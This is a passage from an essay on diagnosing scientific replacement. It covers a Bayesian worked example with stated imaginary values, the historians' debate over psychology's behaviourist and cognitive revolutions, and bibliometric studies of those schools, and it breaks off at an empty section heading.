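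Citations arrive late. The first papers on polywater came out in Russian in 1962, but the rush to study it began only after an American group reported confirming the discovery in 1969. A citation analysis done in 1967 would have missed the rush. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so a new approach can look weaker than it is. An old approach still receives citations for work that nobody continues. Azoulay and colleagues reduced the bias against recent papers by ranking each paper only against others from the same year.

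The last error is to judge too early. Cold fusion papers rose by a third in 1990, then fell by half in 1991. Quantum computing, by contrast, might have looked stagnant in 1990. Its first papers in the database date from 1967, but its collaborations did not become denser until new algorithms appeared around 1995. There is no standard waiting time, but an observer can at least write down in advance which result, by which date, would change the diagnosis.

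### A worked example

Each sign is weak alone, so it helps to combine several, and probability theory gives a way to do this. The numbers in this example are made up.

A new approach has been challenging an older one for eight years. Before looking at the evidence, an observer thinks that fragmentation is the likeliest outcome, with a probability of 50 per cent, against 30 per cent for fashion and 20 per cent for replacement. The observer then learns three things:

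- The new approach's share of papers in general journals has risen from 10 to 50 per cent.
- Most new doctoral students have joined it.
- It has solved a problem that supporters of the older approach had called important, and they accept the solution.

For each observation, the observer estimates how likely it would be under each diagnosis. These estimates are called likelihoods. They do not have to add up to 1 across a row, because each answers a separate question. If the observations are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, the rule is to multiply:

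$$P(D \mid E_1, E_2, E_3) \propto P(D) \times P(E_1 \mid D) \times P(E_2 \mid D) \times P(E_3 \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is a diagnosis and $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the observations. The probability of each diagnosis is its product divided by the sum of all three products.

| Imaginary values | Replacement | Fragmentation | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of the rising share | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
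| Likelihood of the students joining | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of the accepted solution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0768 | 0.0040 | 0.0126 |
| Updated probability | 82.2% | 4.3% | 13.5% |

The odds of replacement, fragmentation and fashion began at 2:5:3 and are now about 19:1:3. Most of the evidence against fashion comes from the solved problem. If the rising share and the students were the only evidence, replacement and fashion would be almost equally likely, at 47 and 46 per cent.

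But students write papers, so if most of them have joined the new approach, that is part of why its share of the journals has risen, and the calculation has counted some of the same evidence twice. To correct this, the observer replaces the likelihood that students join with the likelihood that they join given that the share has already risen, $P(E_2 \mid E_1, D)$. In the extreme case where a rising share always comes with an influx of students, this likelihood is 1 under every diagnosis, so the influx adds no further evidence. The updated probabilities are then 70 per cent for replacement, 15 per cent for fragmentation and 15 per cent for fashion.

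The probability of fragmentation has more than tripled, because the overlapping observations were the main evidence against it. If the observations overlap only partly, the result falls in between. For example, if the likelihoods of the observation about students, given the rising share, are 0.9 under replacement, 0.6 under fragmentation and 0.8 under fashion, the probabilities of the three are 75, 10 and 15 per cent respectively.

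The answer also depends on guesses that nobody can check precisely. If an accepted solution had a likelihood of 0.3 under fashion instead of 0.1, the probability of fashion in the original calculation would be 32 per cent. An observer should therefore try a range of values and be wary of a conclusion that only one of them supports. Someone who suspects that the two groups are becoming separate specialties should include that possibility among the diagnoses from the start, because a diagnosis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

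## The behaviourist and cognitive revolutions: the historians' argument

Many signs of replacement take decades to appear, so old disputes make the best test cases. Psychology textbooks describe a behaviourist revolution that began in 1913 and a cognitive revolution that began around 1956, but historians still argue about whether either happened.

### The standard story

Costall (2006), in *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, finds that most textbooks divide psychology's history into the same three stages. In the first, psychologists studied consciousness, mainly through introspection, in which people observe and report their own experience. Textbooks usually date this stage from 1879 and name the German Wilhelm Wundt as the founder. The second began in 1913, when the American John B. Watson declared that psychology should be the science of behaviour. Behaviourists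 looked for laws linking stimuli to responses, often in experiments on animals, and most of them distrusted explanations that mentioned inner mental states. The best known, B. F. Skinner, studied how rewards shape behaviour.

In the third stage, cognitive psychologists made the mind a subject of study again. They infer from people's behaviour what happens between the stimulus and the response, and they often picture the mind as something like a computer that takes in information, transforms it and uses the result to act. George Miller, one of their leaders, dated the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, during a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At the symposium, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described their work on a thinking computer program, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that existing theories of language were inadequate. Baars (1986) dates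 the change more loosely, to between 1955 and 1965, in *The Cognitive Revolution*, a history built around interviews with psychologists from both camps.

### The case against a behaviourist revolution

Leahey applies his five questions to each revolution. On the first, he finds that Watson had no orthodoxy to overthrow. Before 1913 psychologists agreed that they studied consciousness by introspection, but disagreed about what introspection was. Wundt wanted immediate reports under controlled, repeatable conditions and rejected armchair self-observation. William James considered it the essential method and found experiments boring. Edward Titchener and a group at Würzburg asked people for long descriptions of experiences they had just had, and got results that others could not repeat. Psychologists also disagreed about what an explanation should look like. Wundt looked for laws of the mind,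 while James wanted to trace conscious events directly to the brain.

Anomalies are hard to find too. The closest was a quarrel in the early 1910s over whether people can think without mental images. Most participants thought the problem was difficult but soluble. The behaviourists never solved it but declared it irrelevant, which Leahey counts against a revolution. That seems a little harsh, since chemists after Lavoisier also stopped asking why metals are alike. But Lavoisier could explain why metals gain weight when roasted, which his opponents had to admit was a problem, and Leahey finds no comparable success for Watson.

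Leahey's main objection is that the change had already happened before Watson's article. Animals cannot introspect, so animal psychologists had argued for years about which behaviours proved that an animal had a mind, and by 1908 at least one had concluded that behaviour could be studied without settling the question. Child psychologists and the makers of mental tests were also moving towards the study of behaviour. Darwin's theory encouraged this, because a thought that never affects what an animal does cannot help it survive. When the American Psychological Association met in 1910, nobody defended the old definition of psychology as the study of consciousness. Watson's article appeared three years later and met little resistance. He did not call it a revolution, and several psychologists of the 1920s and early 1930s thought his angry tone had made it look newer than it was.

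Even those who think there was a behaviourist revolution admit that behaviourism was largely American. Leahey accepts that the subject matter of psychology changed deeply between 1892 and 1912, and denies only that the change involved an overthrow.

### The case against a cognitive revolution

If behaviourism was never a paradigm, cognitive psychologists could not have replaced one. Leahey lists the questions on which behaviourists disagreed. Some left consciousness out of science because it is private, while others thought science had to explain everything. Some wanted explanations in terms of the nervous system. They also disagreed about "intervening variables", states that theorists place between stimulus and response. Skinner rejected them. Clark Hull used them as stand-ins for processes in the body, Edward Tolman thought they referred to real but unconscious mental states, and others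 regarded them as convenient fictions. Leahey thinks a paradigm is supposed to settle such questions, so a movement that keeps debating them does not have one.

Leahey also finds that the pressure for change came mostly from outside psychology. Newell and Simon published their early work in economics and computer science, and Chomsky was a linguist who had happened to meet some psychologists. Psychologists were uneasy about stimulus-response theories, especially as accounts of human behaviour, but Leahey considers this unease vague and finds no particular result that forced them to change.

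The change also took too long to be a short, sharp struggle. It ran from 1948, when a symposium on the brain raised some of the main issues, to at least 1971. There was little behaviourism to overthrow abroad. Miller recalled attacking behaviourism in a 1963 talk at Oxford, which puzzled his audience. He later learned that England had three behaviourists and that none of them had attended.

Finally, Leahey doubts that cognitive psychology is a new paradigm. In 1913 Watson wanted to predict the response from the stimulus, and in 1980 Simon and K. Anders Ericsson wanted computer models that would do much the same. Cognitive psychologists agree that people take in information, form representations of the world and act on them, but this would also describe Tolman's view. Leahey concludes that cognitive psychology is a new form of the study of behaviour, with the computer as its model.

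Leahey would rather tell the history of psychology as several research traditions in Laudan's sense. One runs from John Locke through Tolman to information processing. Another runs from the British associationists through Hull to today's neural networks. Each has made progress, and none has driven out the rest. He allows one possible revolution, the founding of scientific psychology by Wundt and James. This exception is odd, because a new science has no normal science to overthrow, so the founding fails his own first question.

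### Anomalies, experiments and a declared paradigm

David Palermo, a psychologist who took part in the change, made the first full case for a Kuhnian revolution in a 1971 article. Dooley, in *Kuhn and Psychology*, describes the article as straightforward and calm. Palermo argued that psychology's first paradigm came from Wundt and its second was behaviourism, which was now in trouble. Neil Warren and L. B. Briskman attacked the article, Palermo answered, and the journal printed four more exchanges over the next two years. Dooley says that by the end the exchanges were no longer about Kuhn or psychology.

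Palermo's list of anomalies began with a 1946 finding that children do not learn to tell things apart the way animals do. This was a problem for behaviourists who expected the same laws of learning to hold for every species. Leahey replies that they had already dealt with it. In the 1950s they proposed that people make hidden responses to a stimulus, and that these act as stimuli in turn, eventually leading to the visible response. These "mediational" theories were doing well in the early 1960s, when the supposed crisis should have been at its height. Palermo also wrongly predicted that psychology's next paradigm would come from Chomsky's linguistics.

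Still, mediational theory had problems of its own. James Jenkins, the Minnesota psychologist who remembered everyone carrying Kuhn's book, had spent years testing whether the theory could explain meaning and grammar. Baars reports that it failed in critical ways, and that Jenkins started over and became a pioneer of the cognitive approach. This failure looks very much like an anomaly, and Jenkins had something to lose by changing his mind. His case is hard to reconcile with Leahey's claim that none of the psychologists Baars interviewed drew attention to anomalies.

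Jenkins may not have been typical, though. Trinity College's *Introduction to the Cognitive Revolution*, a page of course notes, points out that Baars wrote the book during and after a stay at Jenkins's research centre. A historian focusing on Stanford or MIT would probably have given Jenkins a smaller part.

Chomsky's objection to behaviourist theories of language was mathematical. Hull and others thought of a sentence as a chain in which each word triggers the next. Anyone can learn to recognise strings of letters such as *abba* and *aabbaa*, in which the second half is the first half in reverse. Getting the second half right requires keeping track of the whole first half, but a chain has a fixed number of states, so it eventually runs out of them as the strings get longer. Chomsky proved that no such chain can produce all the strings of this kind, or the sentences of a language with a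 similar structure.

The proof depends on sentences having no maximum length, but real speakers have limits. A chain with enough states could cover every sentence anyone will ever say. But Chomsky and Miller also argued that people can understand more sentences than there are seconds in a lifetime, so they cannot have learned them one at a time by conditioning. Together the two arguments are a serious problem for simple chains, but less of one for a behaviourist willing to postulate more structure, which is roughly what the mediational theorists had begun to do.

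Baars thinks psychologists were persuaded mainly by experiments. Wundt had found that people who glimpse a grid of letters can report only three to six of them but insist they saw more. In 1960 George Sperling tested this by showing people 12 letters in three rows for about a tenth of a second, then sounding a tone to indicate which row to report. They could name the letters in whichever row he asked for. Since they did not know the row in advance, they must have briefly held nearly the whole grid in mind, even though they could never report all of it.

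Many behaviourists held that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. On that view, it makes little sense to say that people remember more than they can report. Sperling's results could persuade them anyway, because the experiment was precise and repeatable by their own standards. Leahey notes that the method was adapted from Wundt's. The experiment therefore gives each side of the historians' argument some support, since its method was old but strict behaviourists would not have drawn its conclusion.

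In a 1979 textbook, three other psychologists, Roy Lachman, Janet Lachman and Earl Butterfield, did present information processing as psychology's new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Their case was reasonable, since even Leahey calls information processing the mainstream of experimental psychology. But a passage Baars quotes from the book shows researchers divided over standards. Some built large computer models of the mind that were too complicated to test by experiment. Most of their colleagues conceded that they were asking the right questions, but some disliked that they relied on argument and did whatever was needed to make a program run.

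### What Kuhn's book did to psychologists

Psychologists were much keener on Kuhn than many philosophers were. Massot's *Recepción y apropiación de la teoría de Kuhn* traces how American psychologists used his theory from the 1970s onwards. They had worried for decades about whether their subject was a science, and Kuhn's theory gave them a history in which it had already been through two of the upheavals typical of mature sciences.

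Leahey calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Most of the people Baars interviewed did not acknowledge a revolution in 1955–65, and Baars agrees that nobody set out to make one. Talk of revolution came later, with two psychologists writing in 1968 that one was "certainly in the making" and Palermo following in 1971. Leahey adds that students in the 1960s were in a rebellious mood and that a scientific revolution was more exciting than learning statistics. He was a graduate student at Illinois from 1970 to 1974, and his article began as a class paper disagreeing with a teacher there who kept telling him that a revolution was going on.

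This explains the word better than it explains the change. Miller called himself a good behaviourist in a 1951 book, but within a few years he was leading others away from behaviourism. Chomsky's attack on Skinner's account of language appeared in 1959 and Sperling's experiment in 1960. Kuhn's book was not published until 1962, so none of the three can have been imitating it.

Baars also explains the silence before 1962 by arguing that psychologists used euphemisms. They wrote "memory" when they meant mental representation, and "selective attention" when they meant consciousness, because the plainer words could ruin their reputations. There is some independent evidence of this pressure. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman found that people were less likely to report taboo words than neutral ones after a very brief glimpse, and suggested that the mind was defending itself. Hundreds of experiments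 followed, but critics found the idea incoherent because, unlike later psychologists, they could not see how anyone could detect a word without perceiving it.

The euphemism theory lets historians count any silence as evidence for a revolution, even though a psychologist who wrote "memory" in 1958 may have meant the word literally. Testing the theory would require private letters or lecture notes in which the same psychologists spoke more freely than they did in print.

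### Discontinuity, return and myth

Greenwood (1999), in *Understanding the "cognitive revolution" in psychology*, thinks the important change was in what theoretical terms were supposed to mean. He rejects most other descriptions of the revolution, including that it was a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense, a smooth development out of liberal behaviourism, or a return to Wundt and Titchener.

In Greenwood's usage, an intervening variable is defined entirely by measurements. "Hunger", for example, might be shorthand for the number of hours since a rat last ate. A hypothetical construct is supposed to be something real, with properties beyond those measured, so it can behave in unexpected ways. Sperling's brief visual memory is an example, since the measurement captures only part of it at a time. If Greenwood is right, Leahey's point that a description of cognitive psychology would also fit Tolman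 is less damaging than it looks, because two theories can both put something between stimulus and response without it being the same kind of thing. But Tolman is an awkward case for Greenwood too, since Leahey says that Tolman took his variables to refer to real mental states. Greenwood can accommodate Tolman because he traces the cognitive tradition back to the 1920s, but that makes the break in the 1950s less sharp.

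Greenwood (2015), in *The cognitive revolution*, still says that there was a genuine break with behaviourist theories, including the mediational ones, though not a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense. He thinks the main stimulus came from outside psychology, and that the empirical problems of later behaviourism made psychologists more receptive to it. This seems a fairer reading of the Jenkins episode than Leahey's, because it recognises the influence of both outside ideas and behaviourism's own failures.

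George Mandler, a former behaviourist who became a leading cognitive psychologist, argued in *Origins of the cognitive (r)evolution* (2002) that psychologists were slowly returning to attitudes that were common before behaviourism and had never died out in other countries. He nonetheless wrote that American behaviourism was replaced because it could not deal with central questions about human beings, a weakness he traced to Watson's belief that human and animal behaviour are continuous. Replacing a framework because it cannot handle important problems is close to Kuhn's idea of replacement, even if the successor came partly from abroad.

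In *Is the cognitive revolution a myth?*, Hobbs and Burman (2009) debated whether psychology had a cognitive revolution. Hobbs argued that "revolution" is the wrong word because a revolution overthrows a regime, and behaviourism never ruled psychology to the exclusion of other approaches. Mainstream psychologists never stopped studying cognition. He suggested that the story might be an origin myth that lets cognitive psychologists pretend to have the unified paradigm many of them would like. He also pointed out that Skinner's own branch, radical behaviourism, has grown since the 1950s in relative isolation from the rest of psychology. If so, at least part of what happened was fragmentation.

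Jeremy Burman thought that "revolution or not" was too simple a question. He gave up the idea of a worldwide revolution but defended a North American one, relying on Miller's remark to Baars that behaviourists had once owned "the power, the honors, the authority, the textbooks, the money". On this view, behaviourists lost control of a profession, whether or not they had ever given it a paradigm. Burman is more convincing on this point, because a regime can tolerate opponents and still be a regime. But Miller was on the winning side and was speaking years later, so the claim needs support from records of who got the posts and grants. Hobbs and Burman were also partly addressing different questions, since Hobbs asked whether everyone had been a behaviourist and Burman asked who had been in charge.

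### Is Leahey's standard too strict?

Some of Leahey's answers could be right without giving his conclusion much support. A replacement can be slow, and it can only happen where the old framework was established. The shortage of anomalies matters less than he supposes, because Kuhn later accepted that a development in a neighbouring field can start a crisis, and the computer fits that description.

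Leahey's conclusion depends on the claim that psychologists never had a paradigm. He relies on a strict test, under which a field that still debates its foundations has no paradigm. Nineteenth-century chemistry would fail this test because chemists disagreed for so long about atoms. Kuhn's treatment of that dispute suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a dispute changed what researchers did.

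By that test, Leahey's case is strong for the years before 1913. Wundt's reports and Titchener's long descriptions were different kinds of data, and a psychologist had to choose between them before starting an experiment. Behaviourism is harder to judge. Tolman's followers thought that a rat in a maze learned a map, and Hull's thought it learned a series of turns. In 1952 Howard Kendler called the question a blind alley, and the Trinity College notes connect this with the behaviourist faith that the laws of learning are the same whatever the task. Psychologists could evidently run rats through mazes without settling the question. The dispute with Skinner was more fundamental, because a researcher who refuses to postulate anything inside the animal will ask different questions about it.

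According to the same notes, ordinary American psychologists seldom belonged to a school and called themselves open-minded about everything except good method. If that is accurate, they shared something like a disciplinary matrix, made up mostly of rules about experiments. Those rules survived the rise of cognitive psychology. De Benedetto (2026) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Paradigm Shift* that cognitive psychologists went on varying one thing and measuring its effect on behaviour, and kept many of the behaviourists' techniques. Terms such as "learning" and "memory" still referred to the same phenomena. This is good evidence that the most widely shared part of American psychology did not change.

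De Benedetto concludes that the two camps were not incommensurable enough for a true paradigm shift, and cites the long debates between Skinner and his cognitive critics as evidence that they could understand each other. Baars, by contrast, read the debates between Skinner and Chomsky as exchanges between two people with almost nothing to say to each other. In any case, incommensurability is a demanding requirement, and plate tectonics might not meet it either, since geologists kept much the same standards.

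Leahey's argument from continuity of aims is also too quick. Any new theory has the same aim as the old one if the aim is described broadly enough. Priestley and Lavoisier, for example, both wanted to explain burning. Baars makes the reverse mistake. He defines the cognitive approach as using behaviour to infer what nobody can observe, but Hull did that too. Definitions this broad settle the question before anyone has looked at the evidence.

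Leahey's better argument concerns the state of cognitive psychology itself. He complains that nearly every small research team has its own experimental "paradigm", in the sense of a standard task. A science can have plenty of those, but he adds that the results are very hard to combine into a general picture of the mind, and he cites Newell and Simon among those who had noticed this. Kuhn expected the results of normal science to accumulate. If those of cognitive psychology did not, behaviourism may have lost its position without any single paradigm replacing it.

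The answer also depends on which psychologists one means. According to Baars, between 1955 and 1965, while experimental psychologists were taking up cognitive ideas, behaviourists were moving into clinical psychology and using Watson's old arguments against psychoanalysis. The case for replacement is strongest for the American experimental psychologists who studied human memory and language, but even they kept the behaviourists' rules for running an experiment.

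## The cognitive revolution in citation counts

Historians of psychology have mostly argued from interviews, memoirs and a few famous papers. Since the early 1990s, other researchers have used counts to estimate each school's share of psychology in each period, to see whether behaviourism shrank as cognitive psychology grew. Their answers differ, largely because they counted different things.

### Specialist journals and flagship journals

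Many psychologists believed that cognitive psychology was displacing behavioural psychology and psychoanalysis. In *Changes in Modern Psychology*, Friman and colleagues (1993) tested this by tracking citations to four leading journals from each school between 1979 and 1988. Citations to the cognitive journals rose, but citations to the behavioural journals were also high and did not fall. Citations to the psychoanalytic journals showed only marginal signs of decline. Friman and colleagues concluded that the figures did not support the idea of a Kuhnian revolution.

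Singer (2023), in *Development of Three Psychology Sub-Disciplines Over the Past 30 Years*, extended the comparison to 2018 and found that citations to all three schools' journals had increased. The increase may be weak evidence about the schools, because psychologists were publishing more papers with longer reference lists, so most surviving journals would have gained citations. Zagaria and Lombardi (2024), in *A new perspective on trends in psychology*, criticise both studies for using raw counts. Singer's result for impact factor, roughly the number of citations per recent article, is harder to dismiss. The behavioural journals' impact factor doubled while that of the cognitive journals rose only slightly, so some kind of behavioural research was evidently doing well.

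Three psychologists, Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik, looked at the centre of the field instead. American Scientist's *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (1998) presents their results for 1967–95. They used three measures:

1. The subject matter of articles in four "flagship" journals, which aim to cover all of psychology.
2. The subject matter of doctoral dissertations.
3. How often the flagship journals cited each school's specialist journals.

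For the first two, they searched for keywords, counting words beginning with "cognit" as cognitive, and "conditioning" and words beginning with "reinforc" as behavioural. Cognitive psychology overtook behavioural psychology in about 1971 by subject matter, but not until about 1979 by citations, probably because citations take longer to reflect a change. If so, Friman and colleagues began counting just as cognitive psychology was taking the lead in citations, and could not have observed the period before that.

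Spear objected to these samples. Flagship journals publish what their editors and contributors consider important, and one of the four, the *Annual Review of Psychology*, invites its articles. Many psychologists who treat patients pay more attention to other journals. The citation counts were also not given as a share of total citations. Flagship citations to the four cognitive journals peaked in 1995 at 344 out of 16,727, or 2.1 per cent, while a single social psychology journal received 574.

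The dissertations don't suggest that cognitive psychology took over the field either. The share with the cognitive keyword exceeded a tenth only between about 1994 and 1997. In the US, 3 to 4 per cent of new psychology doctorates from 1983 to 2004 were in cognitive psychology, and about half were in clinical and counselling psychology. Spear concluded that cognitive psychology had become one specialty among many.

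This is a good argument against the claim that cognitive psychology took over psychology as a whole. The argument is weaker against the claim that cognitive psychology took over experimental psychology, because most therapists were never competing for influence in that field.

### How large was behaviourism?

Spear also searched all the peer-reviewed articles in PsycINFO, a large psychology database, and found that behavioural keywords became much more common between 1950 and 1970, then fell back to their 1950 level. If behaviourism had dominated psychology until the cognitive revolution, these keywords should have been common all along.

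Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, examined the earlier period using 119,278 English-language papers from 1920 to 1970. They used co-citation analysis to group the 200 or so most-cited authors of each decade. They avoided classifying authors by keywords because many old papers have no abstract, and a behaviourist could easily write a title without the word "conditioning".

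For any two authors, the software compares how often papers cite both with how often they would by chance. Suppose one paper in ten cites Hull and one in twenty cites Tolman. By chance, one in 200 would cite both. If one in 50 does, that is four times as often as expected, so the software will tend to put Hull and Tolman in the same cluster. The researchers then label a cluster "behaviourist" if it contains most of the authors whom historians call behaviourists.

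Behaviourists received 19 per cent of the citations in 1920–30, 30 per cent in the 1930s, and 27 or 28 per cent in each of the next three decades. The largest cluster was always that of psychologists who measured intelligence, personality and other differences between people. Freud was the most-cited individual from the 1930s onwards.

These figures count against the textbook story, but whether behaviourism was "dominant" depends on which schools it is compared with. Mental testers and behaviourists were mostly asking different questions, so it may be fairer to compare behaviourists with the Gestalt psychologists and their other rivals in the study of learning and perception. In 1920–30 the behaviourist cluster had 2,280 citations and the rival cluster 3,149. In 1951–60 the figures were 18,696 and 7,848. Behaviourists' share of the combined citations had risen from 42 to 70 per cent, so there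 does seem to have been a leading school to overthrow within experimental psychology.

Braat and colleagues also mapped the 100 most common terms in the papers' titles. The cluster of typically behaviourist terms, such as "reinforcement" and "extinction", grew from nine terms in the 1920s to 23 in the 1950s, although behaviourists' share of citations barely changed after the 1930s. Behaviourists may have published many papers that few people cited, or psychologists outside the school may have taken up its methods and topics. If the second explanation is right, behaviourism's influence was wider than its share of citations, which would fit the historians' evidence that American psychologists of all kinds shared rules about experiments.

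Braat and colleagues warn that "dominance" is a vague idea and that other measures could give other answers. They suggest studying textbooks and dissertations.

### Two schools side by side

In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to the years when the revolution is supposed to have happened. They divided 332,498 articles, published in 529 English-language journals between 1946 and 1990, into nine five-year periods.

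For each period they made maps of different sizes, covering roughly the 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 most-cited authors. The larger maps include many lesser-known psychologists as well as the leaders of the field. They discarded maps that included authors with fewer than five citations, because chance affected the clusters in those maps too much. The table gives the range across the remaining maps.

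| Period | Behaviourist share of citations | Cognitive share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | No cluster |
| 1951–55 | 18–31% | No cluster |
| 1956–60 | 15–37% | No cluster |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

Engelen and colleagues place the peak of behaviourism in the late 1950s and early 1960s, later than most histories do. Among the top 200 authors, its share peaked at 38 per cent in 1961–65. But the behaviourist cluster also included Miller, Jerome Bruner and other pioneers of cognitive psychology, who had their own cluster on the larger maps for the same years. Behaviourism peaked in 1951–55 among the top 800 authors and in 1971–75 among the top 12,800.

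The split was already visible before Kuhn's book appeared. Engelen and colleagues took the behaviourist cluster for 1956–60 and made a new map using only articles by its members. Miller, Bruner and Noam Chomsky appeared in one group and Skinner in another.

For the next ten to fifteen years, cognitive psychology gained share mainly from mental testing and psychoanalysis, and took little from behaviourism. Psychoanalysts' share fell from 15–17 per cent in 1961–65 to 5–6 per cent a decade later. Behaviourism did not fall steeply until the late 1970s and the 1980s, so an observer in 1975 could reasonably have concluded that psychology had gained a second experimental school and would keep both.

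Cognitive psychologists overtook behaviourists first among the leading authors. In 1971–75, cognitive psychologists led by 26 to 21 per cent among the top 800 authors, but behaviourists led by 25 to 16 per cent among the top 12,800. Engelen and colleagues suggest that many psychologists who had trained as behaviourists remained behaviourists. Someone who read only the leading authors would have dated the change several years too early for the rest of the profession.

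The clusters sometimes mix schools. One early map grouped Norman Maier with the behaviourists because authors often cited his experiments on rats, which challenged behaviourist principles. By the late 1970s, cognitive clusters often merged with those of developmental psychologists, and Jean Piaget, who had studied children's thinking for decades, became their most-cited author on most maps. Some of the growth of "cognitive psychology" therefore comes from a change in how the software grouped people. For 1986–90, the smallest map has no behaviourist cluster, and Skinner appears among the cognitive psychologists.

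### Why two studies of the 1980s disagree

Friman and colleagues found no decline in behavioural psychology between 1979 and 1988, whereas Engelen and colleagues found a collapse. The results differ partly because Friman and colleagues counted citations, while Engelen and colleagues mainly measured shares.

The last column of this table gives each map's total citations multiplied by the behaviourists' share. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded to whole percentages.

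| Authors on the map | Period | All citations | Behaviourist share | Behaviourist citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 1961–65 | 110,815 | 22% | 24,400 |
| About 800 | 1976–80 | 260,794 | 21% | 54,800 |
| About 800 | 1986–90 | 343,994 | 5% | 17,200 |
| About 12,800 | 1976–80 | 728,671 | 16% | 116,600 |
| About 12,800 | 1981–85 | 888,669 | 11% | 97,800 |
| About 12,800 | 1986–90 | 1,044,239 | 9% | 94,000 |

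Behaviourists' citations more than doubled between 1961–65 and 1976–80, but their share of the top-800 map hardly changed because the field grew at about the same rate.

On the largest map, the share fell by almost half between 1976–80 and 1986–90, but the number of citations fell by only about a fifth. Nearly all of the drop in citations came by 1981–85, and the small difference between then and 1986–90 could be due to rounding. Raw counts from a broad sample could therefore look almost flat for most of the period Friman and colleagues studied.

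Yet counting can't be the whole explanation, because the number of behaviourist citations among the top 800 authors also fell, by more than two-thirds. The two studies must have tracked partly different work. Two of the four behavioural journals that Friman and colleagues chose were about behaviour therapy, and a third was about applied behaviour analysis. Engelen and colleagues' maps put Albert Bandura and other authors important to behaviour therapy in a separate psychotherapy cluster, so much of the research in those journals probably did not count as behaviourism on the maps.

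Both results can then be right. Behavioural methods flourished in clinics and schools while behaviourism lost its place in the study of learning and memory. Spear's figures for 2004 are consistent with this, since two behavioural journals and no cognitive ones were among the 25 that a leading clinical journal cited most. So is Baars's remark that behaviourists were moving into clinical psychology during the supposed revolution.

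### Younger authors and outside influences

If cognitive psychology won by attracting the next generation, its leading authors should have been younger than behaviourism's. Engelen and colleagues looked up the birth years of the 25 most-cited authors in each school. In 1961–65 the median age was 46.5 for behaviourists and 47 for cognitive psychologists. The 40 most-cited authors in the rest of psychology had a median age of 53.5, so both schools were relatively young. In 1966–70 the median was 51.5 for behaviourists and 43.4 for cognitive psychologists.

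This is some evidence that ambitious newcomers began to prefer cognitive psychology in the late 1960s, after it had become established. But the measure covers only people who were already famous, and it counts dead authors as though they were still ageing. By 1986–90, the leading cognitive psychologists had a higher median age than the leading behaviourists, 57.5 against 53.5. Counting the new doctoral students in each school would be a more direct test.

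From the 1960s to the 1980s, only about 5 to 10 per cent of the journal articles that leading cognitive psychologists cited came from journals outside psychology. For behaviourists, the figure was 15 to 19 per cent by the late 1980s. The cognitive psychologists cited six prominent journals of neuroscience, artificial intelligence and linguistics no more than about 60 times a year in total. This was the more surprising finding, because cognitive psychologists often describe their field as interdisciplinary, and historians give much of the credit for its rise to computer science and linguistics.

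The difference may partly reflect how journals were classified, because *Animal Behavior*, which behaviourists often cited, was counted as outside psychology. It may also mean that behaviourists were publishing and reading elsewhere as the general psychology journals turned to cognitive topics. The low figure for cognitive psychology does not refute the historians, because an outside idea can start a change in a few years, after which researchers mostly cite each other. Roger Brown, Chomsky and David Palermo, the three authors whose citations grew fastest in the cognitive cluster in 1966–70, all worked on language. None of them ever reached the cluster's top ten, which by the 1970s consisted mostly of psychologists who studied memory, attention and perception.

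### From cognitive psychology to cognitive neuroscience

Some philosophers think cognitive psychology has since had its own revolution. Classical cognitive psychologists explained a mental task by breaking it into steps, much as a programmer would, and did not need to know where in the brain each step happened. Cognitive neuroscientists want to find the parts of the brain that carry out the steps. The philosophers Boone and Piccinini called this change a paradigm shift.

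Petrovich and Viola (2022) tested the idea in *The "cognitive neuroscience revolution" is not a (Kuhnian) revolution*, using two predictions they took from Kuhn. If the two approaches were incommensurable, researchers in one field should stop citing the other. If opponents of a new paradigm rarely convert, few people should publish in both fields.

Neither prediction held. In data from 1,451 journals over about forty years, neuroscience journals increased the share of their citations that went to psychology, and experimental psychology journals almost doubled the share that went to neuroscience. The exchange is still very unequal, since experimental psychology journals now direct about 17 per cent of their citations to neuroscience journals but receive about 2 per cent of the neuroscience journals' citations.

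Petrovich and Viola then used a second database to count authors who had published in both fields in the same year. The share of psychology authors who also published in neuroscience rose from 13 per cent in 1980 to 17 per cent in 2020. Their figures imply that the share of neuroscience authors who also published in psychology rose more, from 9 to 16 per cent. They conclude that the two fields have been joining up, and prefer to describe the change as the development of a research tradition in Laudan's sense.

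This conclusion is probably right, but the second test is weak because established scientists often convert during a replacement. Researchers may also put their names on more papers each year than they did in 1980, which would make an author more likely to appear in two fields.

Zagaria and Lombardi provide better evidence, because they tracked the older approach's share of articles. They searched PsycINFO at roughly three-year intervals from 1979 to 2020, using about ten search terms for each school. The share of all peer-reviewed articles with neuroscience terms rose from about 10 to 25 per cent, then fell to about 20. The share with cognitive terms rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. The share with both rose from almost zero to just over 5 per cent, and to almost 15 per cent in the four journals with the highest impact factors. If neuroscience had replaced cognitive psychology, the cognitive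 share should have fallen, as behaviourism's share did from about 10 per cent to almost nothing.

They also searched articles in languages other than English, where psychoanalytic terms still appeared in about 15 per cent of papers in 2020. Studies of English-language journals, including the two co-citation studies, would miss these papers. An approach that has nearly disappeared from the best-known journals may still be important to psychologists who write for colleagues in their own country.

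Zagaria and Lombardi argue that psychology still has no paradigm, partly on the grounds that fewer than 40 per cent of articles contain any cognitive or neuroscience terms. That does not follow, because a framework that everyone accepted might also produce few keywords. Researchers often leave out of an abstract what they expect every reader to take for granted. The low figure does show that most psychologists do not present their work as a contribution to either school.

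### What became of the behaviourists

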